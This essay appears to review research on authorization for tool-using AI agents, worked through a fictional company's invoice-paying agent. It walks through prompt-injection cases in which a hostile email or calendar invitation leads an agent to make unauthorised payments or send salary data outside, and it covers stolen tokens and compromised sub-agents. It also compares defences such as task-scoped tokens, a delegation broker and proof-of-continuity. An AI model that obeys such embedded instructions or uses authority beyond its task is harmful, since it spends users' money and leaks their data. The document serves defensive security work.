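Payables has to read email to find invoices, and anyone can send Marlow an email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem. The agent has permission to read a message but not to take instructions from it. If it follows them anyway, the sender can use the user's authority. The damage depends on how much authority the agent holds at that moment, and a crude message can do as much harm as a clever one. Filters and training make each attempt less likely to succeed, but the sender can keep trying.

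Their invoice example runs as follows:

1. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. One message contains text telling the agent to make a payment.
3. The agent passes this on to a finance agent, without mentioning that the original task was read-only.
4. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the tool pays.

The payment service authenticates the caller correctly but can't detect that an email prompted the request. If the finance agent's only token carried the signed task "summarise invoices", and the payment service checked that task, it would refuse the request.

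Priya's case is harder because her task does allow a payment. Suppose Corbel receives a valid token with either a vague task or an exact one, and checks the invoice number and the limit wherever the token contains them. After payables has read a hostile email, the results could be:

| Payment that the agent requests | "Handle supplier invoices" | "Invoice 118, at most €400" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invoice 118, €385, to the supplier's usual account | Allows | Allows |
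| Invoice 119, €385 | Allows | Refuses |
| Invoice 118, €4,000 | Allows | Refuses |
| Invoice 118, €385, to an account named in the email | Allows | Allows |
| Invoice 118, €385, for the second time | Allows | Allows |

The exact task stops two of the four harmful payments, while the vague task stops none, although its signature is just as valid. To stop the other two, the task would also have to specify the bank account and allow only one payment, or Corbel would have to enforce both rules from its own records.

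The software also has to fix these values before the agent reads any email. If the model reads the supplier's message before it turns Priya's sentence into fields, the message can influence the fields, and the provider will sign the result. Surapani and colleagues mention PAuth, a research system that derives exact permissions from a natural-language request. They caution that such requests can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

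In another example, worked through on paper rather than run as an experiment, they trace a denied request step by step. A user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and the software immediately limits the task to reading that week's calendar. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant tries to look up the salary and then to send an email, and the enforcement software blocks both attempts because neither action is part of the task. It doesn't have to detect that the invitation is malicious.

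The outcome depends on where the check takes place. A check at the email service can establish only that the token is valid and the recipient is outside. Unless the token also contains the task, the service has to block all outside email or let this one through. Software that runs the agent can detect that the request came from an invitation, but an agent can bypass that software by calling the email service directly. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in both places.

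Some tasks are hard to express in exact fields. In their example, a user with a $1,500 limit asks an agent to book "the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday", and the agent finds a fare of $847. The limit would block a $3,000 charge, but they found no standard way to turn "cheapest flight" into permission to charge exactly $847, or to withdraw the payment authority if the user cancels halfway through.

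Their wider review rates ten kinds of security mechanism against seven requirements, using 89 sources. The weakest area is limiting what an agent may do or learn through a series of permitted actions, where no mechanism rated better than partial. They also assessed three ways of connecting agents to services: an MCP server, Amazon's Bedrock Agents and a hypothetical workflow between two organisations. None of the three narrows an agent's authority when it hands work to another agent. The ratings are judgements by two of the researchers about published work, so they leave out undocumented systems.

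Surapani and colleagues conclude that more cryptography can't close the remaining gap. A signature can show that the holder of a key delegated some authority, but not that Priya meant this particular payment. For payments and other serious actions, they recommend asking the user to approve again on a screen that shows the exact action and what prompted it.

### A broker for hijacked agents

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assume that an attacker controls everything the model produces. They count a system as secure only if the agent still can't exceed the authority delegated to it. They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions through injected text, and a compromised sub-agent.

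They first examined three toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, along with MCP's authorisation specification. They tested LangGraph by running a scripted agent in place of a model and checking whether its forbidden tool calls went through. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. By default, the three toolkits provide none of the eight protections the paper lists and leave access control to developers. MCP offers partial protection against stolen tokens, because each token works at only one server. The ratings for MCP are inconsistent on key rotation and revocation, which one table lists as partly covered and another as absent.

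Dantuluri and Sundi then wrote a broker, about 160 lines of code that every tool call must pass through. Whenever one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that can only have the same or fewer permissions and that works only for the receiving agent. They compared it with a default setup of their own, in which every agent uses the same broad token and the model decides what is permitted:

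| Test | Default setup | Broker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The four threats | All four succeed | Blocks all four |
| Direct attacks on the broker's design | Not applicable | Resists all 11 |
| Random and altered tokens | Not applicable | Accepts 0 of 200,000 |
| Actions open to a compromised sub-agent, average of 2,000 scenarios | 8,100 of 8,100 | 1.5 of 8,100 |
| Time per check | Not applicable | About 2.6 microseconds |

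Some of these figures are less informative than they look. Random forgeries almost never pass a sound signature check, so the 200,000 failures mainly confirm that the code runs the check. The average of 1.5 actions reflects the size of the tasks the researchers assigned. The more useful finding is that a sub-agent's access stays the same as the company adds tools, whereas under the default setup it grows with each one.

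The tests used simulated actions and no live model, and the researchers have not yet built the broker into any of the toolkits. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code. In one further test, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also pose as the agent it belonged to, so the protection against theft depends on how reliably the system identifies agents.

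The broker could restrict the payables agent to invoice 118 if somebody wrote that limit into the agent's token. If Marlow delegated "pay supplier invoices" instead, a hijacked agent could pay any of them, and the broker would approve each payment. Dantuluri and Sundi describe a confused deputy as an authorised agent that is manipulated into doing something nobody intended. A permission check can stop such an action only if it falls outside the agent's permissions.

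### Authority that belongs to another request

Even an exact task may not protect Marlow if payables has other credentials. Suppose payables also holds a token for a nightly run that pays every approved invoice. While working on Priya's task, it reads a hostile email with an instruction to pay invoice 119, which is in Marlow's system but wasn't mentioned by Priya. Her token wouldn't allow that payment, but payables could use the nightly token, and Corbel would pay because it received a valid token from its rightful holder.

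Gallo argues that holding a token shows what an agent can do, but not whether that authority came from the request it is now carrying out. Tying the token to the agent's private key doesn't help, because the agent rightfully holds its tokens whether or not they came from that request.

Proof-of-Continuity, Gallo's alternative, treats a request as a chain of steps. Each step must prove that it continues the previous one, and may pass on the same authority or less, but never more. If C₀ is the authority that Priya gave and Cₙ is what remains after n steps, then:

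```
C0 = { (pay up to €400, invoice 118) }
Cn ⊆ ... ⊆ C1 ⊆ C0

(pay, invoice 119) ∉ C0, so no later step may pay it
```

Gallo also proves a limit on systems that ignore the chain. Let A(o, r, ℓ) be the decision on operation o and resource r in a request with history ℓ. If the decision depends only on possession of a suitable token, then for any two histories

```
A(o, r, ℓ) = A(o, r, ℓ')
```

Corbel would therefore treat a request to pay invoice 119 the same way whether it came from the nightly run or from Priya's hijacked task. Gallo concludes that a system can't have all three of these properties: decisions that ignore a request's history, agents that hold authority of their own, and safety from confused deputies. Since services need some authority of their own, Gallo would give up decisions that ignore history.

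The proof is sound, but it follows almost directly from the definitions, since a check that ignores a request's history can't separate two requests that differ only in their history. It also applies to fewer tokens than the argument may suggest, because Gallo accepts that a token is continuity-aware if it contains the request's context and the receiving service reads that context. A transaction token meets this condition within one company, and Hardy's capabilities meet it for a single step. The weakness arises when a service bases its decision only on permissions, whatever kind of token carries them.

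Gallo assumes that nobody can forge the proof linking one step to the next, and leaves how to construct that proof to other work. The paper includes no implementation or experiment, and its model covers only a single chain of steps, while agents often split work among several other agents. Gallo also leaves open whether revocation should stop a chain already under way. Two organisations that describe permissions differently would need a translation between them, and the model will accept the result even if the translation grants too many permissions.

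A vague request weakens this method too. If Priya tells payables to "pay the supplier invoices", C₀ includes invoice 119, and paying it is a valid continuation. A hijacked agent could also pass the payment off as part of the nightly run, a loophole Gallo concedes.

Marlow can reduce that risk without a new protocol by giving the nightly token to a separate program that never reads email. Payables would then hold only the token for Priya's task, which Corbel would not accept for paying invoice 119.
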